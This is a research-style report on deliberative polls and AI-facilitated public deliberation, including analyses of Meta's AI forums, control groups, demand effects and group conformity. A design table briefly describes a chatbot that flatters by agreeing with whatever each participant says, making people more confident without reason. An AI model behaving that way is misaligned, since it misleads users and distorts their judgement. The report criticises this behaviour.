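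A question can also contain an argument. In one published conversation, a participant who favoured work requirements for Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, said that good health leads to wealth. The AI pointed out that people may need to be healthy to work, and asked how this fitted with the idea that they should contribute to society to receive assistance. This is a common argument against work requirements. The participant found the reasoning somewhat circular, and their support fell from 5 to 4 by the end of the group discussion.

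This may be a good example of informing, since the participant could examine the argument and had supplied part of it. The AI's overall fairness depends on whether it challenged opponents of the requirements equally well. Organisers could check this by having people from both sides read a sample of conversations and list the arguments that the AI's questions imply.

Enríquez (2025), in *Beyond argumentation*, tested a similar approach in two experiments with 5,000 participants. The AI prompted people to spell out the arguments for their position and, according to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), added no outside information. On issues including abortion and gun regulation, people with extreme positions became more moderate than those whose AI only corrected their grammar. They also donated more across party lines. The effects only partly persisted after a month.

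The changes apparently came from participants considering other perspectives more, since their arguments did not improve. Participants felt as much in control with the questioning AI as in the other conditions, but this is weak evidence that they weren't steered, as almost half of Fisher and colleagues' participants failed to recognise a deliberate slant. The effects were also largest among people who were unsure of their views or readily followed political leaders. These people may have had the most to gain from reflection, but may also have been the most likely to pick up a hint that the organisers preferred moderate answers.

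Questions don't always make people more moderate. In Li and colleagues' experiment, participants' positions were about as extreme after reflecting with the AI as after watching the video, while written reflection made them slightly more extreme. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), 527 Americans argued for or against their own position, either with a chatbot or in an essay. The chatbot did not generally improve attitudes towards the other side more than the essay did, and its effect depended on how the researchers designed the dialogue. Moderation is the wrong measure of success for a public deliberation, because someone who has considered the evidence may have good reasons for an extreme position.

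### Which design features inform people

No experiment described here compared all three designs on the same issues, so any recommendation involves some judgement. The evidence supports these choices:

| Design choice | More likely to inform | More likely to push people one way |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Help participants explain and test their own views | Move participants to a set position, including the middle |
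| Facts | A few at a time, from material that both sides have checked | Dozens of claims that the model chooses and nobody has time to examine |
| Counterarguments | Equally strong ones for supporters and opponents | Strong ones for only one side |
| Response to disagreement | Keep relevant objections in view | Agree with whatever the participant says |

Unlike the other choices, having the chatbot agree with everyone pushes each person further in the direction they already lean. This may leave the average opinion unchanged while making participants more confident for no good reason.

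An AI doesn't have to avoid arguments altogether. In two experiments with 1,035 American adults, summarised by the Social Science Research Council, people's views were less extreme after a chatbot argued against them than after a conversation about something else. When the chatbot also accepted other views and asked questions, people felt warmer towards those who disagreed with them and were more aware that their own knowledge might be limited.

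For most deliberations, the best choice is probably a balanced text that everyone reads, followed by an AI that asks short questions and raises objections to every position. But neither Hewitt and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested whether participants had learned any facts, and Walter relied on people's own reports of learning. An organiser should therefore run a pilot that randomly assigns people to the AI, to written reflection on the same questions, or to the text alone, and then tests them on facts that each side considers important. If the AI shifts average opinion further than the alternatives but people learn no more from it, the organiser should find out why before using it in the real event.

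## Measuring how far opinions moved, and whether the event moved them

People who answer the same survey twice often give different answers even if nothing much happened in between. They may have followed the news, or thought more about a question because a pollster asked it. Someone who gave a 10 on a whim the first time may give an 8 the second time. Unusually high or low answers tend to move back towards the average, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If researchers only compare answers from before and after the deliberation, they count all of these changes as its effects.

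A control group shows how much people's opinions change without the event. In Meta's October 2023 forum on chatbots, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States deliberated for a weekend, and 1,108 others only answered the two surveys. Meta's 2024 forum on AI agents had nearly 900 participants in five countries and 1,033 controls. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (April 2025), the main purpose of those controls was to "demonstrate" that any changes resulted from the event. "Test" would be a better word, because controls sometimes show that the event had little to do with a change.

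### Subtracting the change that would have happened anyway

The standard calculation is the difference in differences:

effect = (participants' average after − participants' average before) − (controls' average after − controls' average before)

One proposal in the 2023 forum was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service, even without informing them. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), the average among Brazilian participants fell from 5.08 to 4.02, while the average among Brazilian controls rose slightly, from 5.75 to 5.85. Using the less rounded changes that Chang and colleagues report, the effect is −1.058 − 0.09 = −1.148. The same proposal lost support among participants in all four countries:

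| Country | Change among participants | Change among controls | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

In Germany, participants' scores dropped by nearly a point, a highly significant change. Scores dropped half as much among the German controls, who had no briefing and no discussion, so a before-and-after comparison of participants alone would have overstated the event's effect. In the United States, the controls' drop was over a third as large as the participants'.

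The subtraction relies on the assumption that the participants would have changed as much as the controls if they had stayed at home, which economists call parallel trends. Organisers can't observe this directly, but they could survey both groups twice before the event and check whether their answers were already moving apart.

A result can also come mostly from a change among the controls. Another proposal would let people use chatbots to help with their relationships without telling the other person. Support among German participants barely changed, from 3.16 to 3.04, but among German controls it fell from 3.88 to 3.31. The difference in differences is +0.45 and statistically significant, so deliberation appears to have increased support. Something may have made Germans more critical of the idea that month, and deliberation may have shielded the participants from it. It seems more likely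 that the controls' first answers were unusually favourable and then moved back towards the average. Organisers should always publish the change in each group alongside the final figure, as Chang and colleagues did, so that readers can spot such cases.

Even a large and reliable effect only shows that the event moved people, not whether it informed or steered them.

### How many results to expect by chance

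The forum asked about 36 proposals in each country. Results count as significant here if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If the event had no effect at all, about 1.8 of the 36 results in each country would still pass this test. The actual numbers were higher:

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant differences in differences | 7 | 8 | 11 | 4 |
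| Of these, significant at the stricter 1% level | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Significant changes among controls alone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Proposals on which the two groups already differed significantly at the start | 3 | 13 | 2 | 1 |

If the proposals were unrelated to one another, seven or more significant results would occur by chance in only about one country in 500, so the totals for Brazil, Germany and Spain would be strong evidence that the event had some effect. Four or more would occur by chance in about one country in ten, so the American total would be much weaker evidence.

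But the proposals are related. Six concern the use of personal data, for example, so someone who becomes more worried about privacy will probably change several of those answers at once. The expected number of false positives is still 1.8, but the actual number varies more. A country with no real effect would more often have no significant results, and also more often have six or seven. The odds above therefore overstate the evidence.

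Stanford could use the data it already has to better estimate how often chance alone would produce seven or eight significant results with these proposals. A computer would randomly shuffle the labels "participant" and "control" several thousand times, keeping each person's answers together, and count the significant results after each shuffle.

Changes in the control group provide a rougher benchmark. The controls took no part in the event, yet their answers changed significantly on 13 of the 144 proposals across the four countries, compared with about seven expected by chance. American controls changed significantly on four proposals, and the American forum had significant effects on the same number. American participants changed significantly on 16 proposals, so a report without a control group could have announced four times as many effects.

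The other 12 American changes may still have been real. Subtracting the controls' change adds the random error in their answers to the error in the participants' answers, so with samples of this size, a difference in differences usually had to be about half a point to count as significant. Real effects of a quarter of a point could easily have gone undetected.

Agreement between countries is stronger evidence than the totals, because the organisers recruited each country's sample separately. The forum had a significant negative effect on support for using past conversations without informing people in three countries, and the estimate in the fourth was also negative. A related proposal would allow the same practice if users knew about it and could delete their history. The effect on support for that proposal was positive and significant in Brazil, Spain and the United States, and the estimate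 in Germany was also positive. By chance alone, a given proposal would show a significant effect in three or more of the four countries only about once in 2,000 times. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the forum made participants less willing to accept hidden use of their conversations, and more willing to accept it when users know about it and can delete their history.

In Brazil, the forum appeared to lower support for having chatbots draw on the perspectives of international organisations, while in Spain it appeared to raise support. The two publics may have responded differently to the same arguments, or one or both results may be due to chance. Organisers could repeat the question with another sample before attributing the difference to national culture.

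One further correction would make all the results less certain. The participants talked in 166 small groups, according to CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page (CDDRL is the Stanford centre that houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab), but the significance tests in the report treat them as separate individuals, which overstates the evidence, as in the Yale experiment on coursework. The usual correction multiplies the variance of the average by

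1 + (average group size − 1) × (share of the variation in people's changes that lies between groups)

Groups had about 9.3 members on average. If only 5% of the variation lay between groups, the variance would be 1.4 times as large and the participants' margin of error about 19% wider. Several results that barely passed the 5% significance threshold might then fail.

Larger samples help with most of these problems. Stanford's 2021 poll on climate and energy had more than twice as many participants as the chatbot forum had in any one country. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* reports that answers to 22 of the poll's 27 most polarised questions changed significantly relative to the controls. Some of the questions are related, so these are not 22 independent findings, but the overlap can't easily explain a total that high.

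### Who turned up

Of the people who expressed interest in the chatbot forum, YouGov invited 3,974 and used the other 1,502 as controls. If it assigned them at random, the two groups would have been alike on average, including in ways that no survey measures. But only 39% of those invited took part and completed the second survey, while 74% of the controls completed it. Participants had to give up a weekend, while controls only had to fill in another questionnaire.

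The comparison is therefore between unusually willing people and a much broader group, and weighting can't correct for that. Subtracting each group's first answers from its later ones removes any fixed difference between the groups, but it doesn't help if the more willing people's opinions would have changed faster anyway, for example because they were reading more about AI that autumn.

In Germany, participants and controls already differed on 13 proposals before the event. Participants were more cautious about several uses of chatbots. They rated romantic relationships with chatbots 3.77 on average, compared with 4.83 among controls. Chang and colleagues call such differences small because both groups were on the same side of the scale. But this gap of about one point is as large as the largest effect in the German forum.

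Five of Germany's eight significant effects concern proposals on which the groups differed at the start, and in all five the groups moved towards each other. If chance contributed to the initial gaps, regression to the mean would produce this pattern without any deliberation. This explanation is less likely for two of the five, because the groups ended up in the opposite order. For instance, support for having chatbots rely mainly on national organisations rose from 5.32 to 5.80 among participants and fell from 6.02 to 5.49 among controls. This was the largest effect in Germany, but more than half of it came from the fall among controls.

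The best solution is an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone whom the organisers invited with everyone in the control group, whether or not they attended. This preserves the original random assignment. The result understates the effect of attending, because it includes people who stayed at home, but organisers can correct for that:

effect on attenders = (difference in differences for everyone invited) ÷ (share who attended)

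The correction assumes that the invitation had no effect on people who didn't attend. In Brazil, 31.7% of those invited attended. Suppose the average rating of hidden data use fell by 0.27 points among everyone invited and rose by 0.09 among controls. The difference would be −0.36, and dividing it by 0.317 gives −1.14, almost exactly the published effect. If the average fell by only 0.09 among everyone invited, the same calculation would give −0.57, and half of the published effect would be due to which invitees attended.

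Stanford can't do this calculation for the 2023 forum, because it sent the second survey only to controls and to people who had attended. The other 2,400 or so never received it. Sending it to them would have cost little, though many would presumably have ignored it, causing a smaller version of the same problem. Low attendance would also make the result less precise, since dividing by 0.317 roughly triples the margin of error.

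Organisers who expect low attendance could use a waiting list. They would ask people to commit to either of two weekends, then randomly choose who attends the first. Those waiting for the second would serve as controls. Both groups would then consist of people willing to give up a weekend, although some would still drop out.

### Why participants liked AI more afterwards

Participants in all of Meta's AI forums between 2023 and 2025 ended up with a more favourable view of AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab combined questions about its effects on everyday life, work and personal life into one measure, the share of people who think AI has a positive impact:

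| Forum | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, chatbots | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| 2024, AI agents | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| | India | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| 2025, AI glasses | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% |

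If views were equally likely to rise or fall, ten rises out of ten would happen about one time in a thousand, so luck is a poor explanation. But Stanford's 2025 report omits how the controls' views of AI changed. It compares the controls with participants only before the event, even though the controls answered both surveys. The 2023 report gives the controls' changes for the 36 proposals but not for this question.

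News about AI probably doesn't explain the 2025 rise. The share of Americans with a favourable view before the event was 11.6 points lower in 2025 than in 2023. The samples and topics differed, but if this reflects a real trend, opinion was falling by about half a point a month, while the forum raised it by nine points. Fewer "don't know" answers could explain more of the rise, since their share fell by five to ten points on most proposals in the 2025 forum.

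If the event did improve people's views, one explanation is that they learned something. In comments published by CDDRL, Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said that the 2023 shift "underscores the value of informed discussion" and was especially notable among people who had been unfamiliar with AI. There is similar evidence from outside Meta's forums. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, describes a deliberative poll with a control group on using AI to resettle refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. Participants became more supportive overall after learning about these uses. However, comparing them with a control group who stayed at home can't show whether the knowledge caused the support, because participants also spent time with other people, briefing writers and experts.

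The other explanation is that the forums promoted the technology. Meta makes AI products, chose the subject of the forums and helped to run them. Such an event can make a technology seem more useful and more normal even if everything in the briefing is true. In the 2025 forum, agreement that AI glasses would help people do what they want in daily life rose by 0.52 points on the ten-point scale, and participants rated the glasses 0.59 points higher for training office workers. Their expectations of how much the glasses would help them in their own work did not change significantly. These results suit Meta, but they could also reflect an accurate judgement of what the glasses are good for.

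Participants' other answers are mixed evidence on whether the event promoted AI. In 2023, the statement that gained the most agreement across the four countries was that chatbots replicate biases in their training data, which is true and unflattering. Participants also turned against the hidden use of conversations, which a company might have liked them to accept. Even so, a company could be quite happy with a public that likes AI in general and asks for a notice and a delete button. Agreement that chatbots will cost students their ability to think critically fell in all four countries, with the largest drop, 7.1 points, in Brazil. That worry is still disputed, so abandoning it is not clear evidence of learning.

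Some people may have come to like AI because they tried it, rather than because of the arguments or the experts. The share of American participants who had ever used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two surveys, and it rose by 7 to 12 points in the other three countries. Chang and colleagues attribute this increase to curiosity after the invitation.

The cheapest way to narrow this down is to publish the controls' answers to the same question. If they also rose by nine points, there would be no effect to explain. If they didn't, organisers could separate the explanations by varying the event:

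| Comparison, with random assignment | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Participants who hear that Meta is the sponsor, and participants who hear only about Stanford until after the second survey | The sponsor's name affects answers |
| The usual briefing, and one that AI's critics helped to write | The choice of material matters |
| Controls who try a chatbot for an hour, and controls who don't | Using the product improves opinions without any deliberation |

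Organisers would need ethical approval to withhold the sponsor's name, and would have to explain the omission promptly afterwards. They should also test whether opinions of AI improved as much among people who learned about its limits as among people who mainly learned about its benefits. If only knowledge of the benefits was associated with a better opinion, the briefing would have informed people selectively.

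A deliberation without a technology company as sponsor would be another useful comparison. In October 2025, a month before the glasses forum, Stanford ran a deliberative poll on regulating AI, and its announcement lists no company as a partner. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes 202 participants from across the United States, with 273 controls, and another 52 participants from Colorado, with 67 controls. They discussed proposals from Colorado's Consumer AI Act. The act covers software that makes predictions and decisions about people in areas such as hiring, health care and housing, rather than chatbots. If an event like this raised general approval of AI as much as Meta's forums did, the sponsor would be a less plausible cause, though the different subject would complicate the comparison.

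The Colorado group is so small that only large effects would be detectable. If answers vary as much as they did among Americans in the 2023 forum, a difference in differences would have to be at least about 0.6 points to be significant in the national sample, and about 1.1 points in Colorado. Only one of the 144 estimates in the 2023 forum was that large.

### How long the changes last

The best long-term evidence comes from America in One Room, a deliberative poll that brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a weekend in September 2019 to discuss five subjects. Another 844 voters served as controls. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) followed both groups until after the presidential election of November 2020.

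They combined answers to the 26 proposals that most divided Republicans and Democrats into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). By the end of the weekend, participants had moved to the left on four subjects and to the right on the economy. Most of these changes had shrunk considerably by July 2020:

| Subject | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
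| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

A third of the overall change remained after ten months, but the event may have had little to do with it. When participants' change is compared with the controls' over the same period, the long-term effects "appear to wash out". Health care looks like an exception in the table, but only the participants' figures are given, so we can't tell whether the event caused that lasting shift.

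Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't undermine a deliberative poll as a form of public consultation, because its purpose is to find out what people think when the arguments are fresh. Afterwards, people forget details and return to their usual friends and news sources. The defence is reasonable, since a jury's verdict also stands even if the jurors can't remember the evidence a year later.

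If participants have gone back to their old opinions, a company has a weaker case for using the results to justify rules that will apply for years. It can say that the public supported the rules after considering them, but not that the public supports them now. Participants may have gone back because they forgot good reasons, or because the weekend influenced them in ways that wore off once they left the group. Organisers could learn more by repeating the knowledge test in the later survey. If people still knew the relevant facts but had gone back to their old opinions, those facts probably weren't what had changed their minds.

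The follow-up also found that participants and controls planned to vote differently. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* reports that in October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% of controls. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that deliberation made people more politically engaged, so that they followed the campaign more closely and connected their policy views to their vote.

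However, this gap is not a difference in differences, and the groups already differed before the event. Participants were about a third of a point more liberal on the policy score, and their group had about three percentage points more Democrats and five fewer Republicans. If everyone voted for their own party, the party imbalance would account for about eight points of the 24-point difference between Biden's leads in the two groups. Fishkin and colleagues show that these initial differences didn't grow as people dropped out, but they were still present. A statistical model that adjusted for people's initial party, policy views and opinions of both candidates still left some of the difference in votes unexplained, mainly among voters with policy scores between 3 and 5. The event may therefore have influenced votes, but by less than the raw gap suggests.

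The 2021 climate poll, which used the automated moderator, also had a follow-up a year later. Participants who considered climate change important when deciding how to vote were more likely to want a Democratic Congress, a connection that was almost absent among controls. There was no similar pattern for crime, which participants had not discussed. This suggests that an online event can have a lasting influence on which issues people connect to their vote. The evidence is weaker than a plain comparison of the two groups, because the researchers asked about the importance of climate change after the event, which may have changed people's answers.

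The published reports on Meta's 2023 and 2025 forums cover two surveys, the second taken after the event. A third survey of participants and controls several months later would show whether the opinions a company cites have lasted until its rules take effect. The organisers should announce in advance which few proposals they will follow up, so that they can't pick the changes that happened to last.

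## Telling persuasion from conformity and from answers given to please

A difference in differences can show how much an event moved opinions, but not whether participants found an argument convincing, went along with their group, or told the organisers what they thought the organisers wanted to hear. Organisers can partly separate these causes, because people who were persuaded should behave differently from those who were conforming or trying to please when the group can't see them, when someone else asks the questions, or when an answer means giving something up.

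### Five tests in order of use

| Test | When to run it | What persuasion predicts | What conformity or a demand effect predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the facilitator's lean | In a pilot | Groups reach similar opinions whichever way the facilitator leans | Groups follow the facilitator |
| Compare public and private answers | During the small groups | The answers match | Public answers are closer to the majority's view |
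| Attach real consequences | At the end of the event | People act on their new opinions | Ratings change, but choices don't |
| Ask for the best case on each side | Straight after the final ratings | People can give the reason that moved them and the best reply to it | People cite what others thought, or give no reason |
| Have an unrelated organisation ask the questions | The same week, and again months later | The new opinions appear whoever asks | They shrink when the organisers aren't asking |

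Organisers can reverse the facilitator's lean by writing two versions of its instructions, one favouring the proposal and one opposing it, and assigning groups to them at random. If the two sets of groups then differ in opinion, the facilitator influenced them, but this could still be persuasion. A facilitator that favours one side usually brings out more arguments for it, and the scripts in the Yale experiment mixed endorsements with reasons in this way. Giving both versions the same arguments and varying only the endorsement would remove this ambiguity. Similar opinions would be reassuring only about the facilitator, since a slanted briefing would have moved all the groups. A deliberately biased facilitator belongs in a pilot, with an explanation to participants afterwards.

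For the second test, half the groups rate a proposal on a screen that every member can see, and the other half rate it privately. Comparing the two sets of ratings can detect people saying one thing and thinking another. It misses anyone who came to believe the majority, which may be why Deutsch and Gerard's students often repeated the group's wrong answer even from behind partitions. It also does little to detect answers given to please the organisers, who read the private ratings too. Different people should give the public and private ratings, since someone who has just taken a position in front of others may stick to it in private to be consistent.

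Participants have more reason to answer sincerely when their answers have real consequences. For example, they could divide $20 of the organisers' money between a group that campaigns against public surveillance and one that supplies AI glasses to blind people. But this choice measures something different from the survey question, because a participant might sincerely want strict rules on recording and still prefer to help blind people. Rewards can also increase conformity, as the theatre tickets did in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment.

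Participants explain both sides after giving their final ratings, because writing out arguments can change their opinions. Supporters and opponents of the proposal can grade the explanations without knowing how the writers voted. But people are good at finding reasons for opinions they picked up in other ways, and those with more education will tend to write better explanations. A one-sided briefing would also give everyone reasons to repeat. Organisers can reduce these problems by also asking for explanations before the event and looking for new reasons afterwards.

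A later survey by an unrelated organisation is the best check on demand effects, but it often changes both who asks the questions and when. If opinions have moved back after six months, participants may have stopped trying to please the organisers, or they may have forgotten good arguments. It would be better to divide participants at random into four groups. The organisers would survey one group immediately and another later, and a polling firm with no visible link to the event would survey the other two at the same two times. The difference between the two organisations' results at the same date then estimates the demand effect, and the difference between dates shows how long the opinions lasted. Participants would have to agree at registration to be contacted by other firms, and the polling firm should include questions on other topics so that people don't recognise the survey.

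### How far people go to please researchers

Participants rarely tell researchers that they are trying to please them, so De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, created demand effects on purpose. They told some participants that the researchers hoped for a high answer and others that the researchers hoped for a low one. If an open request changes people's answers only a little, a hint that they have to work out for themselves should change them even less.

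Seven online experiments with about 19,000 people in total covered 11 standard tasks from economics, such as investing money and reporting coin flips. The weak version of the instructions said that the researchers expected participants to do more, or less, of something than they normally would. The strong version said "You will do us a favor if you" do more, or less.

One of the tasks was the dictator game, in which people decide how much of $1 to give to a stranger. These are the average gifts in cents:

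| Strength of the request | Asked to give less | No request | Asked to give more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 31.8 | 31.3 | 38.2 |
| Strong | 25.1 | 28.2 | 43.4 |

The results from the weak requests imply that people with no wish to please the researchers would give between 31.8 and 38.2 cents. The strong requests imply a wider range, from 25.1 to 43.4 cents. In the weak experiment, people who received no request gave an average of 31.3 cents, just below the narrower range. Chance can easily explain so small a difference, since the ends of the range also have margins of error.

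Across the 11 tasks, the range was on average 0.13 standard deviations wide with weak requests, and never wider than 0.29. With strong requests, it averaged about 0.6 and reached 1.06. De Quidt and colleagues conclude that demand effects in typical experiments are probably modest, but that people respond to a clear signal.

The same method can put limits on the difference between two groups, by combining the requests in the least and most favourable ways:

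lowest effect = (treated group, asked for low answers) − (comparison group, asked for high answers)

highest effect = (treated group, asked for high answers) − (comparison group, asked for low answers)

In one task, people pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes and earned a point for each pair. Paying them a cent per 100 points raised the average score by 541 points. The range for this increase was 530 to 588 points with weak requests and 177 to 949 with strong ones. Even the wider range excludes zero, so a wish to please can't explain the whole effect of the payment.

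An organiser could add this to a deliberative poll by repeating a few questions at the end of the final survey and telling respondents that the organisers expect either high or low support. Suppose participants and controls both start with an average of 5.0. Afterwards, participants average 6.9 when told that the organisers expect high support and 6.5 when told that they expect low support. The controls average 5.3 and 5.1, respectively. The effect of the event is then between 1.2 (6.5 − 5.3) and 1.8 (6.9 − 5.1).

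The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that people generally comply with such requests rather than defy them, and there is good evidence for this. When de Quidt and colleagues gave the same people a task before and after a strong request, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change and 5% moved the opposite way. The second is that the request is at least as strong a signal as whatever participants had already worked out. No one can check this directly, and it is the harder of the two to defend at a live event.

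Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, found even less sign that people answer to please researchers. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. In one experiment, people chose between news stories from outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC. Some read that the researchers expected them to prefer outlets friendly to their own party, and others read the opposite. Neither message detectably changed the result.

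Even a bonus of 25 cents for confirming the hypothesis usually made no difference. The clearest exception was an experiment on whether Americans are less willing to attack a country if it is a democracy. The bonus increased the effect of calling the country a democracy by 14 percentage points among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, but didn't detectably increase it in a more representative sample.

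Many participants may not have noticed what the researchers wanted. About a third of those who received no information could pick the hypothesis from a list, and in the first two surveys, telling participants the hypothesis raised that share by only 10 to 22 percentage points. In a 2019 blog post, *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention*, Gaurav Sood argues that inattention explains the lack of demand effects. Mummolo and Peterson also consider inattention a likely obstacle to such effects.

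### Would these results hold at a weekend event?

People who have spent two days discussing a subject are probably paying attention. They have also met staff, moderators and experts, and usually know who paid for the event. Mummolo and Peterson describe automated online surveys as one of the least likely settings for demand effects, because in laboratories the signals of what is expected come mainly from contact with researchers. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a forum with a named sponsor.

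A deliberative poll asks the same questions before and after deliberation, which also makes its purpose easier to guess. Researchers often argue that this is harmless by citing a 2021 article that, as *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out, rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of relatively professional survey-takers.

Organisers can use De Quidt and colleagues' method to measure how their own participants respond to a request. The study's numbers transfer less well, but they give a sense of scale. If answers on a scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of about 3 points, the weak requests correspond to a difference of about 0.4 points and the strong ones to about 1.8. In Meta's 2023 forum, 0.4 points would be a large part of most effects, and 1.8 points would exceed all of them.

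Organisers of live events should probably use the strong requests as well as the weak ones. De Quidt and colleagues compared their results with five earlier dictator-game studies. Four varied how anonymous participants were, and the fifth, in Sierra Leone, varied whether a white foreigner was present. These changes altered giving by about 21% on average, slightly more than the 17% difference between the weak requests but well below the 42% difference between the strong ones. The comparison is rough, because anonymity can affect generosity for reasons other than a wish to please researchers.

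Demand effects also depend on participants agreeing about what the organisers want. At a forum that Meta sponsors and Stanford runs, some participants may think the organisers want enthusiasm for AI and others may think they want caution, so their attempts to please would partly cancel out. After the last survey, organisers can ask participants what they think the sponsor and the university each hoped to hear. If most thought the sponsor wanted looser rules but the group moved towards stricter ones, a wish to please the sponsor is a poor explanation for the change.

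Answers given to please are easier to prevent than to measure. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with them. In a deliberation, that would include telling participants that the organisers have no preferred answer, and making sure that this is true of the people who run the event.

### Do groups push their members towards agreement or extremes?

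In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch gave 123 college students the line-matching task that Deutsch and Gerard later borrowed. Everyone else in each student's group was secretly working for him. When the others all gave the same wrong answer, the students repeated it 37% of the time, though they made almost no mistakes when they judged the lines alone. About a quarter of the students never gave in.

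Asch then interviewed the participants. Some of those who gave in most often had decided that they must be wrong and the group right, while others said they hadn't wanted to spoil his results. The same wrong answer could therefore come from a changed belief or from a demand effect, and Asch could not have told which from the answers alone.

In a variation of Asch's conformity experiment, students gave in to the majority only about a quarter as often when one other person in the room gave the correct answer. Deliberative groups usually contain at least one dissenter, so the pressure to conform should be weaker in them than in Asch's main experiment. A summary that leaves out the only dissenter could remove this protection.

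The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002) that discussion tends to move groups further in the direction they already lean. One explanation is social comparison, in which people adjust their position to stand well with the group. The other is that members hear more arguments for the side the group already favors. If six of eight members want to ban AI glasses from cafés, the group might know nine arguments for a ban and three against. Members would then hear mostly one side and become more extreme through persuasion, without any wish to fit in. Showing that arguments changed people's minds therefore doesn't show that the discussion was balanced.

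Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for such effects in 21 deliberative polls, with 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue. They measured whether members' opinions became more alike (homogenisation), and whether the group's average moved towards the nearer end of the scale (polarisation) or towards the initial opinions of members more advantaged by gender, education or income (domination).

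Suppose four people hold views on a scale from 0 to 1. Two women start at 0.5 and 0.6, and two men at 0.8 and 0.9. After deliberation, both women are at 0.7 and both men at 0.8.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | Standard deviation before − standard deviation after | 0.16 − 0.05 = 0.11 |
| Polarisation | Movement of the average towards the nearer end of the scale | From 0.70 to 0.75 = 0.05 |
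| Domination | Movement of the average towards the men's initial average of 0.85 | From 0.70 to 0.75 = 0.05 |

All three figures are positive, but that doesn't prove that the men pressured the women, who may have heard a good argument. Luskin and colleagues therefore looked at the pattern across many groups. They reasoned that social pressure should make the figures positive on average, while weighing the arguments has no obvious tendency to. They found no strong or routine homogenisation, polarisation or domination. Opinions became slightly more alike, and groups tended to move slightly away from the extremes and from the opinions of their advantaged members.

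This is good evidence against Sunstein's prediction for deliberative polls, although Fishkin, who invented the format, co-wrote the paper. It doesn't refute the prediction for like-minded groups, which were Sunstein's main concern. Deliberative polls mix people at random, give them arguments on both sides and don't ask them to agree. A group that has to approve a joint statement drafted by an AI mediator might behave differently.

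The averages can also hide pressure. If half the groups conformed to their most confident member, and that member was as likely to be poor as rich, the domination measure would average zero. The measures can't detect a push that affects every group either. If a slanted briefing moved every group from 0.6 to 0.4, the shift would register as moderation on the polarisation measure, because the groups had moved away from the end of the scale they started closer to.

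### Evidence that reasons change opinions

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, asked whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom. They argue that if everyone moves towards the average by the same proportion, the ranking of participants from least to most supportive stays the same, which would fit conformity or regression to the mean. If former sceptics end up more supportive than former supporters, people are more likely to have reconsidered.

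They measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares every possible pair of people:

τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that reverse it) ÷ all pairs

If three people move from 2, 5 and 8 to 4, 7 and 10, all three pairs keep their order and τ is 1, even though everyone changed their answer. If they move to 6, 5 and 8 instead, one pair reverses and τ is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33.

Goyal and colleagues applied this to two of Meta's forums:

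| | 2022 forum, 32 countries | 2023 forum, 4 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Participants and controls | 6,342 and 6,101 | 1,529 and 1,094 |
| Typical (median) τ among participants | 0.248 | 0.327 |
| Typical (median) τ among controls | 0.296 | 0.385 |
| Questions with more reordering among participants | 69 of 71 | 41 of 44 |

The order of people's answers changes a good deal even without a discussion, so the controls matter. Deliberation added a modest amount of change on almost every question.

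Opinions also became more alike among the controls, on 97% of questions in 2022 and 98% in 2023, and their variance typically fell by 6% to 7%. Some of the slight convergence in Luskin and colleagues' study may therefore come from asking people twice. Among the 2022 participants, variance rose on 39% of the questions, which conformity across the whole event would not easily explain.

Conformity within small groups could still reorder people. Suppose a woman who starts at 4 joins a group of supporters, and a man who starts at 6 joins a group of opponents. If each drifts towards their own group, she may end at 6 and he at 4, reversing their order even if neither heard a good argument. Calculating τ separately within each small group would help, because members who merely drift towards their group's average should keep their order within it.

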